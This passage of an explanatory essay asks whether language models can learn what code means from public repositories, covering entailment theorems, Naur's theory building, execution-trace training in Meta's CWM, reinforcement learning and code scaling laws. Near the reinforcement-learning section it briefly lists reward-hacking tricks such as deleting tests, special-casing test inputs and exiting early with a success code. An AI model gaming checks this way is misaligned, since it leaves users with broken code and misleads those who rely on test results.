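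The theorem does not show that running code teaches more than reading assertions about it, which is its most important limit for the debate about grounding. A learner that ran the programs for n = 3, 10 and 50 would see `True` three times in either language, and would be no better off. It would still have to stop gathering evidence before it is given the question. Running the code with n = 60 after that would help, but the definition of emulation does not let δ consult anything.

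An appendix to the paper considers text by many authors with different beliefs, which is closer to what real repositories contain. If the oracle reports two expressions as equal whenever they are equal for at least one author, even infinitely many assertions may not determine which expressions are equal. GitHub is a mixture of this kind, since a Python 2 project may contain an assertion that `mean([1, 2])` is 1, while a Python 3 project contains one that it is 1.5. However, the rest of the file often shows which version it uses. For example, Python 2 programs tend to use `print` without parentheses, and a model that detects this can keep the two sets of rules separate.

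### Training a model on equations

Even where assertions contain enough information, ordinary training might not extract it. Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested this in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), using a small language of logic whose expressions combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". For example, ((¬T) ∨ F) is false. They trained an 87-million-parameter network with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on lines of the form `a=b`, where a and b are expressions with the same truth value. None of the 819 million training sequences stated a truth value outright by setting an expression equal to plain T or F.

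The team then trained a probe to tell from the model's activations whether two new expressions were equal. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% for an untrained network of the same design. The model itself was right 97.0% of the time when tested directly on the value of single expressions. Next-token prediction on statements of equality had therefore taught the model to evaluate expressions it had never seen. Bender and Koller could reply that the equations are partial grounding, but nobody had built into this model a way to recognize them.

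The result depended on details of the data that repositories may lack. The probe did no better than chance unless the training set included lines that set an expression equal to itself, such as `a=a`. Programmers have little reason to write the equivalent, `assert x == x`. The probe's accuracy also fell to 79.9% in a variant of the language where an earlier part of an expression could reverse the meaning of T. Direct evaluation fell to 91.1% on average, with large differences between versions of the prompt. Accuracy in the variant was still well above chance, but variables in real programs depend on context throughout, so the method may work less well on real code.

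The experiment also shows that a probe can fail to detect knowledge that a model can use. A second model, trained to fill in missing symbols, scored 50.1% with the same simple probe but 95.4% when the researchers tested it directly.

### Meaning in what people leave unsaid

Most of a repository's English text, such as comments and discussions, contains nothing as explicit as an assertion. The linguist Christopher Potts and others replied to Bender and Koller that ordinary text still carries information about meaning, because people try to be truthful and informative. Someone who writes "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. To predict which sentence comes next, a model may therefore have to represent which sentences contradict or imply others.

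Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this reply into a theorem about entailment. A sentence x entails y if y is true in every situation where x is true. In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. A speaker who has just said x believes it, and so could equally well repeat it. If x entails y, the speaker also believes y in every such case, so y is just as probable as the repetition. If x does not entail y, some speakers who say x will not believe y, and y is less probable.

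Real people do not pick true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore proved a second version for speakers who balance the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people do. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. An ideal language model, which assigns the correct probability to every possible text, would therefore contain the information needed to decide whether one sentence entails another.

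This does not contradict the theorem about the hidden bound, because an ideal model has the exact probabilities of infinitely many texts, whereas the earlier learner had only finitely many comparisons. In the languages with a hidden bound, an ideal model would have the probability that a programmer asserts `leq()` for n = 60, and for every other n. The two results suggest that the difficulty is how much text a learner needs, which Bender and Koller called irrelevant.

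Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that applying the test by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A neural model may need much less because it can generalize, but the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetitions are so rare that a model can estimate their probability badly with almost no effect on its average loss, just as it can with the empty list in `mean`.

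In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), including some of the same researchers, tried the test on real models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labeled. The test's scores separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, and on the general collections they did so more clearly in models that were better at predicting text. But the theory predicts that entailed sentences will be less probable, because it assumes people avoid saying what they have already implied, and the models mostly gave those sentences a higher probability.

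The researchers looked for the reason in books, news, reviews and other text, and found that people repeat themselves far more than the theory predicts. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences they examined followed from the five before them. They estimated that a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000. Models do seem to pick up something related to meaning from plain text, but not by the route in the proof. Part of what they pick up may be shallow, because entailed sentences also tend to share words with the text before them, and the team's baseline used only sentence length. Bender and Koller had already cited evidence that an earlier model relied on such overlap.

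It is safer to assume that people write what is true in tests than in prose, because a false assertion makes a test fail and somebody usually fixes it before publishing the code. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues more broadly that predicting valid programs is close to the real goal of programming because compilers and tests keep the two aligned. On this account, a model can find candidate programs through statistical pattern matching, while a compiler, type checker or test suite confirms which ones are correct.

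With this division of labor, Bender and Koller could be right about the model, and it could still write working software. Potts has since gone further. In Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, Potts sees a lot of evidence that models are learning to map linguistic forms to human concepts, and describes them as "on the road to true understanding". The Java thought experiment distinguishes between these two views because the model must give a program's output without a compiler to check the answer. On unfamiliar programs, a model that had learned Java's rules from text would pass this test, while one that relied on outside tools for everything it got right about program behavior would fail.

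## The case that repositories record code but not the reasons for it

A model could pass Bender and Koller's Java test and still make the newcomer's mistake in the weather project, because it would know that `mean` crashes on an empty list but not what the crash is for. Critics who raise this objection can concede that a model fully understands what code does when it runs. They claim that knowledge of what the software is meant to do and why it was designed that way mostly stays with the people who built it, so a model trained on what those people published never encounters it.

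### Naur's theory of programming

*Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the computer scientist Peter Naur, is the classic statement of this case. Naur describes programming as matching what a program does when run to some activity in the world. He argues that its main product is the programmers' own knowledge of how the two fit together, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He calls this knowledge a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

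Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler. Group A had written it for a particular language and computer, and it worked very well. Group B then had to write a compiler for a slightly extended language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group A supplied the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B sent group A its plans for the extensions. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

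Group B finished its compiler, and other programmers in its organization later took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the producer's programmers could easily solve.

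These are two anecdotes, partly second-hand, and Naur does not compare them with projects where newcomers managed on documents alone. In the compiler case, group A had written down its design ideas and group B still failed to apply them, so the problem was not quite a lack of recorded reasons. A model trained on excellent documentation might fail in the same way, or it might do better if group B's trouble was that people find long documents hard to absorb.

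Naur argues that no document could fully convey a programmer's theory of a program. To fit a new demand into the program, a programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already handles. Naur argues that nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for resemblances between faces or tunes, so nobody can write the theory down as rules. New programmers acquire it by working alongside people who already have it. Naur considers a program dead once that team breaks up, even if it still runs, and he considers rebuilding its theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible". He recommends that a new team usually discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

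Naur's comparison with recognizing faces is a problem for anyone who uses his argument against language models, because neural networks learned to recognize faces from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. A skill that nobody can reduce to rules may still be learnable from enough examples, although a convention that only one project uses may provide only one.

### What authorship gives a programmer

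Researchers can test part of Naur's claim on people. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program unaided, produced another with a chat model's help, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted small errors in all three programs, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, and asked the participants to find them.

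| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Writing the code had therefore given people something that the description and the finished code did not. Some of this was memory, since participants said they had remembered the original line for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% in the code they had produced with the model. But writing a program unaided took longer, about 25 minutes on average compared with under 15 with the model.

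The experiment is only a rough measure of a theory in Naur's sense. The programs were single methods, the test came in the same session, and spotting a planted error requires knowing what the code should do but not why a project needs it. Naur was writing about large programs that people work on for many years, where a program's author could have a much bigger advantage.

### Can a language model have the theory?

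Several recent writers have applied Naur's argument to language models. In *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, Dave (2025) argues that people develop theories by doing the work, whereas models "ingest the output of work". On this view, reading a program's source cannot give the reader the mind that produced it, and a model that answers questions about the program only appears to have a theory of it.

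That last step is hard to reconcile with Ryle's definition, which Dave also quotes. If having a theory means being able to do something, explain it and answer queries about it, then good explanations and answers are evidence of a theory. Dave's point about doing the work is more persuasive, at least against a model trained only on finished code.

However, AI agents now do some programming. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that their logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works, followed by attempts to confirm or disprove them. Goedecke doubts that anyone could debug a million-line codebase without building a theory of how it works, but allows that agents may be matching the codebase to similar systems in their training data. Only about 10% of what agents produce for Goedecke ends up in a proposed change, and most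 of the rest conflicts with Goedecke's understanding of the system.

Goedecke sees a bigger problem in agents having to build their theory of a program from scratch each time they start. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, explains that a model's parameters do not change while a programmer works with it, so anything it needs from one session must be given to it as text in the next. If Naur is right that text cannot hold the theory, only the programmer can retain it between sessions. Burke contrasts Naur with the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who thought that well-written prose could convey a program's theory and designed tools for writing code and essay together. Burke has built a language on that principle for people and agents to share, but has not yet tested whether it helps.

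*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) takes a position between Naur's and Knuth's. Storey describes a student team that was building a product quickly but came to a standstill in the eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey calls the loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt" and the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt". Repairing cognitive debt requires conversation and joint work. For intent debt, Storey recommends recording each decision as it is made, along with the rejected options, because the reasons may be impossible to recover later. Without such records, an agent may optimize for the wrong objective.

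### How much of the reasoning gets written down

Public projects do record some of the reasons for their code. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, read everything they could link to 63 commits from five widely used Java projects, including commit messages, comments, issues, pull requests and reviews. They found a statement of the change's goal for 61 commits, the need behind it for 34, and alternatives the developers had considered for only 9. They found no mention of a constraint on how to make the change, the category closest to what must stay true when someone edits the code.

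Some of these changes may have had no constraint worth mentioning, so a count of zero does not prove that anything was lost. But the sample favored commits whose reasons were likely to be on record, and a typical repository probably records fewer.

The reasons were also scattered. The message for one commit in OkHttp, a library for web requests, records only that it drops support for a protocol extension called ALPN. A comment in the source file mentions a bug in Android 4.4. Two issues explain that the bug could crash programs, and one of them discusses possible workarounds. Across the sample, alternatives appeared only in issues, pull requests and reviews, so a training set of source files and commit messages would not include any alternatives.

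Models can often find the reasons for code when people have written them down. *SWE-QA* (2025) tested models on questions about whole repositories, with tools for exploring the code. The average score was 71.48 on questions about design rationale and 61.84 on questions that required exploring the architecture. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) reports a similar gap, 70.13 against 61.59. *SWE-QA* suggests that models do well when comments or notes state the answer explicitly. Such a test presumably leaves out reasons that nobody recorded, because the people who wrote it would have no correct answer to grade against.

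Code can include some of the reasons behind it. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates radiation doses. It contains a number for the output of one treatment machine, a comment identifying the measurement it came from, and a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. The test can detect when the number is out of date, but the program does not explain why an error below 2% is acceptable. Similarly, a test in the weather project checking that an empty list puts a station offline would have caught the newcomer's mistake without explaining the design.

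Another approach is to generate the missing reasoning. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) treats a finished repository as the result of a long intellectual process, and uses several agents to simulate the planning and decisions that might have led to it. It keeps a refined thought only if that thought makes the real code easier to predict. This could give a model much better training data, but a plausible but false reason can make the code as easy to predict as the true one does. For example, "Averaging nothing makes no sense, so let it fail" would explain the crash in `mean`, but it leaves out the weather stations.

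### Chollet's million product descriptions

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, doubted that even a much better record of intent would be enough. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras Blog, he imagined a dataset of perhaps millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code that engineers wrote to meet it. He claimed that even with this data, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the appropriate codebase.

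Chollet's argument is about how deep learning models learn, not about reasons missing from repositories. He describes a deep learning model as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that maps points in one space to points in another. It can learn a task only if a network of practical size can represent the task as a smooth mapping and the training examples cover the space densely. Chollet thought most programs did not meet these conditions, and that larger networks and more data would help only superficially.

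Chollet's prediction was wrong. He listed programming among the things out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them", yet deep learning models now write the first draft of a large share of the changes on GitHub and build whole projects from written specifications, which is the task he described. Those models learned from much more than pairs of descriptions and code, including millions of checked attempts, so nobody has run Chollet's exact experiment. But he ruled out deep learning in general, not just training on one dataset.

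The argument leaves out that a model can take many steps. A language model runs through its layers again for every token, with its earlier output as part of the input, and an agent can run draft code and revise it. The whole process need not be a smooth transformation, even if each pass is.

### The likely author and the person asking

A model may produce a worse program than it is able to write, because next-token prediction trains it to match what an author would probably have written. To test this, Codex's developers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, with mistakes such as off-by-one indexes that often let the program run but give a wrong answer. They gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none. In some prompts they added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained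 bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. The developers thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts were too unusual for the model, because GitHub has plenty of code with such mistakes.

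A calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate prediction can have this effect. If a stands for a type of author, the chance of a bug in the next solution is

p(bug | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) · p(bug | a)

Suppose half of all authors are careful and make mistakes in 10% of their solutions, while the other half are careless and make mistakes in 60%. Without any earlier solutions from an author, the chance of a bug in the next one is 35%. Three buggy solutions make it over 99% likely that the author is careless, which raises the chance to about 60%. Three correct solutions lower it to about 14%. A perfect predictor would reproduce these rates, but the person asking wants as few bugs as possible in every case. Larger models are presumably better at inferring what kind of author wrote the code they are continuing, which would explain why the gap grew with model size.

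Later training changes what the model learns to produce. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose whom the model imitates, and reinforcement learning favors programs that pass the checks, however rare such programs are on GitHub. Codex's developers also proposed having people rate the model's output and labeling training code by quality so that users could ask for good code. These methods bring the model closer to producing what the user wants, but only as far as the examples, labels or checks capture it. If the weather project had no test for offline stations, a version of `mean` that returned zero for an empty list could earn the full reward.

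The effect seems to have persisted after the first rounds of such training. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on completing code that was prone to bugs. On average, the models produced 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. The difficulty of the code could explain the even split, but 44.44% of the bugs were identical to ones that programmers had already made. Either the models were reproducing typical mistakes or they had memorized these particular ones.

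### What code does and what it was probably meant to do

The pull toward typical code also affects how models describe programs. For *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues had a model explain a program in plain English. They then made a small change to the program's behavior, called a mutation, and had the model explain the new version in a fresh session. A person compared the two summaries and judged whether they revealed the change.

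GPT-4's summaries reflected 76.5% of changes to single functions but only 17.3% of changes to programs with several classes and threads. Some summaries were true but too general to mention the altered detail, which is more likely with longer programs. Others were false. When the researchers removed a line that advanced a counter in a well-known sorting algorithm, GPT-4 still reported that the counter advanced. It also reported that a function called `get_min` "returned the smallest element" after they had changed it to return the last one. In these cases, GPT-4 described what such code usually does.

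Newer models do this much less. On 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each, GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, where GPT-4 had done worst.

In more than 48% of the cases it caught, GPT-5.2 also called the altered code a bug or otherwise wrong. This requires some idea of what the code is for, so models evidently learn a good deal about common purposes from public code. A model can learn what a function called `get_min` should return from thousands of other examples. But all the changes in this study were planted mistakes, so treating a departure from the usual pattern as an error was fairly safe. The missing check for an empty list in `mean` looks like another such mistake, but the weather project's team left it out on purpose.

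## The case that models must also run code

The newcomer who thought the crash in `mean` was a bug could have learned otherwise by running the weather project with one silent station and seeing what happened to the error. Programmers experiment like this all the time, and Jain and others argue that models need the same kind of experience. They accept that static code is a useful start but think it contains too little about what happens when a program runs.

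*CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a large collection of training data for code models, uses the line `x = foo(y)` to illustrate the problem. From such lines a model learns what a function call looks like, but not which values `x` can take or which branches of `foo` run. On this account, next-token prediction gives only a sparse signal about what programs do. Optimists could agree but reply that a large enough model can learn what it needs from a sparse signal, while their opponents would rather strengthen it.

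Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried this on a large scale in *CWM*. They argue that software engineers can predict how a line of code will change a program's variables and how an edit to a project will change its output, but that model developers rarely try to teach language models this before the last stages of training. The team started earlier with its Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 8 trillion tokens, about 30% of them code, then midtrained it on another 5 trillion. Data they had made to teach these predictions supplied 30% of the midtraining mixture.

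### Making repositories run

Running a stranger's project can take a lot of work because it needs the right version of Python and the right libraries, and the installation instructions may be out of date. The Meta team saved each working setup as a Docker image, a file from which a computer can start an isolated copy of the project with everything installed.

An agent called RepoAgent built some of these images by reading a project's documentation, installing its dependencies and checking that a good number of the project's tests passed. Another program, Activ, relied on the scripts that many projects keep for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests a project automatically. These scripts tend to be more accurate than documentation, because GitHub reports a failure as soon as they stop working. The two methods produced over 35,000 images.

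The team then collected execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables at each step as it runs. It traced over 120 million Python functions, using inputs from a language model and from fuzzing, which tries many automatically varied inputs. It also traced the tests of more than 21,000 repository images, and both correct and incorrect model-written solutions to contest problems.

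A function that adds up a list, as `mean` has to, is enough to show the format:

```python
def total(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        t += x
    return t
```

The call `total([2, 4])` returns 6. In the team's format, the trace of this call pairs each line with the values of the variables just before the line runs, and leaves out values that have not changed since the previous step.

| Line about to run | New or changed variables |
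|---|---|
| `def total(xs):` | xs = [2, 4] |
| `t = 0` | none |
| `for x in xs:` | t = 0 |
| `t += x` | x = 2 |
| `for x in xs:` | t = 2 |
| `t += x` | x = 4 |
| `for x in xs:` | t = 6 |
| `return t` | none (returns 6) |

In training, the model gets the source code and predicts the trace one token at a time. The team used the same next-token prediction loss as before and changed only the training text. A unit test such as `assert total([2, 4]) == 6` gives only the input and the result, whereas a trace also gives every step between them. The trace leaves out global variables and the program's effects on the outside world, such as writing a file. The team also had another model rewrite traces as plain-English explanations, discarded any that ended with the wrong output, and kept 75 million for ordinary functions.

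Finally, the team collected 3 million agent sessions from 3,150 repositories. In each session, an existing language model tried to repair a project by reading and editing files and running commands. In 55% of the sessions, the model worked on a real issue from GitHub. In the others, the software had planted a bug, such as two swapped variables or a deleted `return` statement, and confirmed that it made tests fail. The team also kept sessions in which the repair failed, since a wrong edit followed by an error message still shows how a project responds. CWM learned to predict both the agent's actions and many of those responses.

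### Predicting execution and fixing bugs

To find out what each kind of data contributed, Copet and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. They pretrained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained copies of it on another trillion tokens each, varying the data.

They tested the copies on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. In its output task, a model gets a function and an input and must give the value the function returns. In its input task, the model gets the function and a returned value and must find an input that produces it. They also used the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, where a model gets a project and the text of an issue and must make changes that pass tests it has not seen. Before this benchmark, each copy went through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement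 learning.

| Data added in midtraining | CruxEval outputs | CruxEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding execution traces to training improved output prediction by 29 points but did not improve bug fixing. Even before fine-tuning, the traces had barely lowered the model's loss on programmers' real fixes (from 0.55 to 0.54), so fine-tuning had not simply erased a benefit.

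One likely reason is that an agent working on SWE-bench can run the code, so it gains little from predicting the output. Much of the work is finding the right file and deciding what the code should do. Agent sessions contain examples of that work, which would explain why they raised the score when traces had not.

The experiment is small, however, and the team reports one result for each mixture. With 500 issues and a single attempt at each, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 3.7-point gain from agent sessions could be partly luck. The jump in output prediction is far too large to be luck. The team never added agent sessions without also adding traces, so traces may have helped the model learn from the sessions. A larger model might make better use of what it knows about execution.

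*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split in Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model. Without extra training, the model correctly predicted 37.8% of CruxEval's outputs. Fine-tuning on functions, inputs and final outputs raised this to 49.3%. Fine-tuning it to write out the variables changed by each line before answering brought it to 79.7%, so much of the benefit came from working through the program in steps. A version that kept updating a single record of the current state made 14,055 correct predictions in a row while following a program that counts in binary.

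The same study found that traces had little effect on how well the model wrote programs. After the researchers mixed traces into ordinary coding data, the model's HumanEval score rose from 56.7% to 58.5%, or three more problems out of 164. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried five versions of traces on three models and found no significant gain in writing code. On a test of program repair, one model scored 39.2% without traces and between 37.0% and 40.5% with them, depending on the version.

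Both studies mostly tested whether knowledge of execution would improve a model's programs without prompting the model to use that knowledge. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) made using it part of the procedure. Their version of CWM writes a solution to a contest problem, predicts what the solution will print for each example input, compares the prediction with the expected output, and then submits or revises the solution. On one collection of problems, it solved 63.2%, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems directly. When it used real outputs instead of predicted ones, it solved 65.3%.

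The procedure also gave the model more computation per problem, which may account for some of the gain. But more computation was not enough on its own, since the procedure lowered the scores of models that lacked the extra training. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 10.6 points. Maimon and colleagues have so far tried the method only on single-file programs. They expect it to be most useful where running code is slow or impossible, because real execution still gave better results.

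### Where simulated execution goes wrong

CWM's mistakes give some idea of what it learned from the traces. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) had it write out traces for CruxEval's functions, and it gave the right output for 85.0%. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

Rahmani then chained simple operations, much as Codex's developers had done. CWM got every five-step chain right for numbers, lists and other data that were not strings, although there were only ten chains for each type of data. It performed the string operations correctly 95.3% of the time when given one at a time. If its mistakes were independent, it would get about 79% of five-step string chains right, but it got only 25%.

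The likely cause is the way software splits text into tokens. The characters `-.` form one token on their own, but in `a-.-.b` they fall into different tokens, so a model that has to split the text at `-.` can't find a matching token. Python avoids this problem because it compares characters.

Long runs caused other problems. A trace grows with every pass through a loop, and 4.1% of traces for HumanEval programs hit the length limit before they finished. Rahmani also had CWM follow programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because CWM wrote a line that was not in the program and continued from there. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM got the final values right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles.

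CWM had therefore learned to update variables very reliably, but it was less reliable at keeping track of its place in the program and at handling text. Scores on short functions in their original form also don't show how well a model would predict the outputs of rewritten versions.

### Reinforcement learning on code

Traces and recorded sessions are examples for a model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and learns from the results of running them.

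Developers make many of the tasks from past fixes in public repositories, as Xiaomi's team did. The model receives the issue and the old code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the model does not receive the tests that will check its work.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a current version of this process. The model's developers used agents to turn changes from repositories into runnable tasks, and added some invented requests for new features. Other agents then audited the tasks. One checked whether the request justified everything the tests required, and another checked whether the tests enforced the requested behavior. If an issue asked for `mean` to handle empty lists, a test that demanded an error message the issue never mentioned should fail the first check, and a test that tried only a non-empty list such as `[2, 4]` should fail the second.

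CWM worked on each task inside an isolated copy of the project. It could take up to 128 turns to read files, edit them and run commands before submitting its change. The software then ran the hidden tests. The reward was 1 if they all passed. If any failed, the reward was 0 when the change closely resembled the programmer's real fix and −1 when it did not, so some of the signal still came from imitating what was in the repository.

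CWM made eight attempts at each task. For attempt i with reward Rᵢ, the training procedure computes an advantage

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ

where μ is the average reward for the group. Suppose two attempts pass, two earn 0 and four earn −1. The average is −0.25 if every attempt counts equally, although Meta's team gave longer attempts more weight. The advantages are then 1.25 for the attempts that passed, 0.25 for the near misses and −0.75 for the rest. The procedure makes the tokens that the model wrote in the first two groups more probable, in proportion to the advantage, and those in the last group less probable. It cannot tell which step in a successful attempt mattered, so it also reinforces wasted steps, and it takes many attempts at many tasks for the useful ones to stand out. CWM's software tasks numbered about 12,600.

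Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, gives full credit to a correct fix even if it looks nothing like the programmer's. The model also practices recovering from its own mistakes, which may differ from those in recorded sessions.

The results suggest that this matters. Jain and collaborators trained one agent to imitate agent sessions, and it solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They trained another by reinforcement learning, with test results as the only reward, and it solved 42.2%. The two agents also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. CWM's score rose from 43% after fine-tuning to 53.9% after the final round of reinforcement learning. Newer systems score considerably higher.

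Reinforcement learning also depends on imitation to get started, because it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. Before Meta's team added sessions in the right format to the fine-tuning data, CWM solved almost no issues because it kept making formatting errors. The team produced these sessions by training earlier versions with reinforcement learning and keeping their best attempts, so even the 43% was partly a product of reinforcement learning. For tasks the fine-tuned model had never solved, the team put the hidden test into the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate to about 30%, and removed the hint later in training.

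It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model what programs do. *CodeRL+* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for correct programs barely improved its predictions of test outputs, while adding a task on execution semantics improved them steadily. CWM got better at predicting outputs during reinforcement learning, although none of the tasks required this. Its CruxEval score rose from 83.3% to 94.3% when it could reason in words first, but went from 67.8% to 66.6% when it had to answer immediately. The team sampled the answers differently before and after reinforcement learning, but the contrast suggests that CWM learned to reason through programs more carefully without getting better at answering immediately.

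Code can also pass the tests without fixing the issue, and training reinforces anything that passes. *Coding or Cheating?* lists known tricks such as deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success code. An agent working in a repository may also be able to find the real fix there, because developers usually build a task by copying the whole project and resetting it to an earlier version.

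### What running adds to public code

These results weigh against answering yes if a model may learn only from what repositories contain. The 8-billion-parameter models trained without traces correctly predicted fewer than half of the outputs of short functions, and adding traces raised that to 74%. Meta's experiment does not rule out that more static code or a larger model could eventually have reached the same accuracy. But traces clearly got there faster, and repositories don't normally contain them, because somebody has to install the project, choose inputs and record what happens when the code runs.

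The wide form, which treats a repository as something to build and run, fares better because most of the raw material was public. The traced functions came from public code, the agent sessions took place in public projects, and many of the reinforcement learning tasks began as GitHub issues. *ProgramGym* (2026) compiles programs from GitHub and generates tests that check only their external behavior. An agent must then reproduce the program, and it can earn the reward with source code that looks nothing like the original.

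CWM is not pure evidence for the wide form either. Other language models supplied many of the inputs, acted in the agent sessions and translated the traces into English, and more than half of the reinforcement learning tasks were contest or mathematics problems. Public code that runs is also much scarcer than public code in general. CWM's traces cover only Python. *CodeAlchemy* recorded traces in 14 languages, but had to discard about three quarters of its files because they produced no trace or gave different traces when rerun.

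## Does more public code keep helping, and is code alone enough?

Most public code has no recorded execution traces, but the optimists hope a model can learn what it needs from the text alone if there is enough of it. Whether there is enough depends on how quickly extra code improves a model and how much code exists.

### How loss falls as models and datasets grow

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to the results of many small training runs, and developers use it to plan runs that they can afford only once. The best-known form is the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a DeepMind model:

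L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted this law to code. They trained 117 models, combining nine sizes with thirteen amounts of data. The models ranged from 0.2 billion to 3.18 billion parameters according to the list of runs, though the abstract gives the largest as 3.8 billion. The data ranged from 2 to 128 billion tokens, nearly all from public GitHub repositories. They tested the models on 6.3 million tokens of closed-source code that experienced engineers had written for real products. They checked that the training data contained no copies of this code, so a model could not get a low loss by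 recalling the test files.

The fit gave

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

For a model with 2.27 billion parameters and 341 billion tokens of code, this comes to

L = 0.2193 + 0.0154 + 0.0276 = 0.2623

The team then trained that model and measured a loss of 0.2538. The prediction was about 3% too high, which is fairly good for a run that used more than twice as much code as any run in the fit.

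More code kept helping across the whole range, but each increase helped less than the last. Doubling the code for this model would lower its predicted loss by only about 0.005, or 2%. A developer would need about ten times as much code to halve the data term.

### Is there a floor?

In the Chinchilla law, doubling the data has the same effect on the loss of a small model as on that of a large one. Luo and colleagues also fitted a newer formula, the Farseer law, in which the effect depends on the model's size:

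L = exp(−0.0047·N^0.239 − 0.8188) + exp(62.8936·N^−0.0614 − 14.0414) · D^(−exp(−0.0209·N^0.1943 − 0.1826))

The part before the plus sign depends only on the model. In the part after it, N changes both the size of the data term and the exponent of D. With the fitted values, going from 128 to 256 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters and by about 0.009 for one with 2.27 billion. The Chinchilla law predicts a drop of 0.007 for both.

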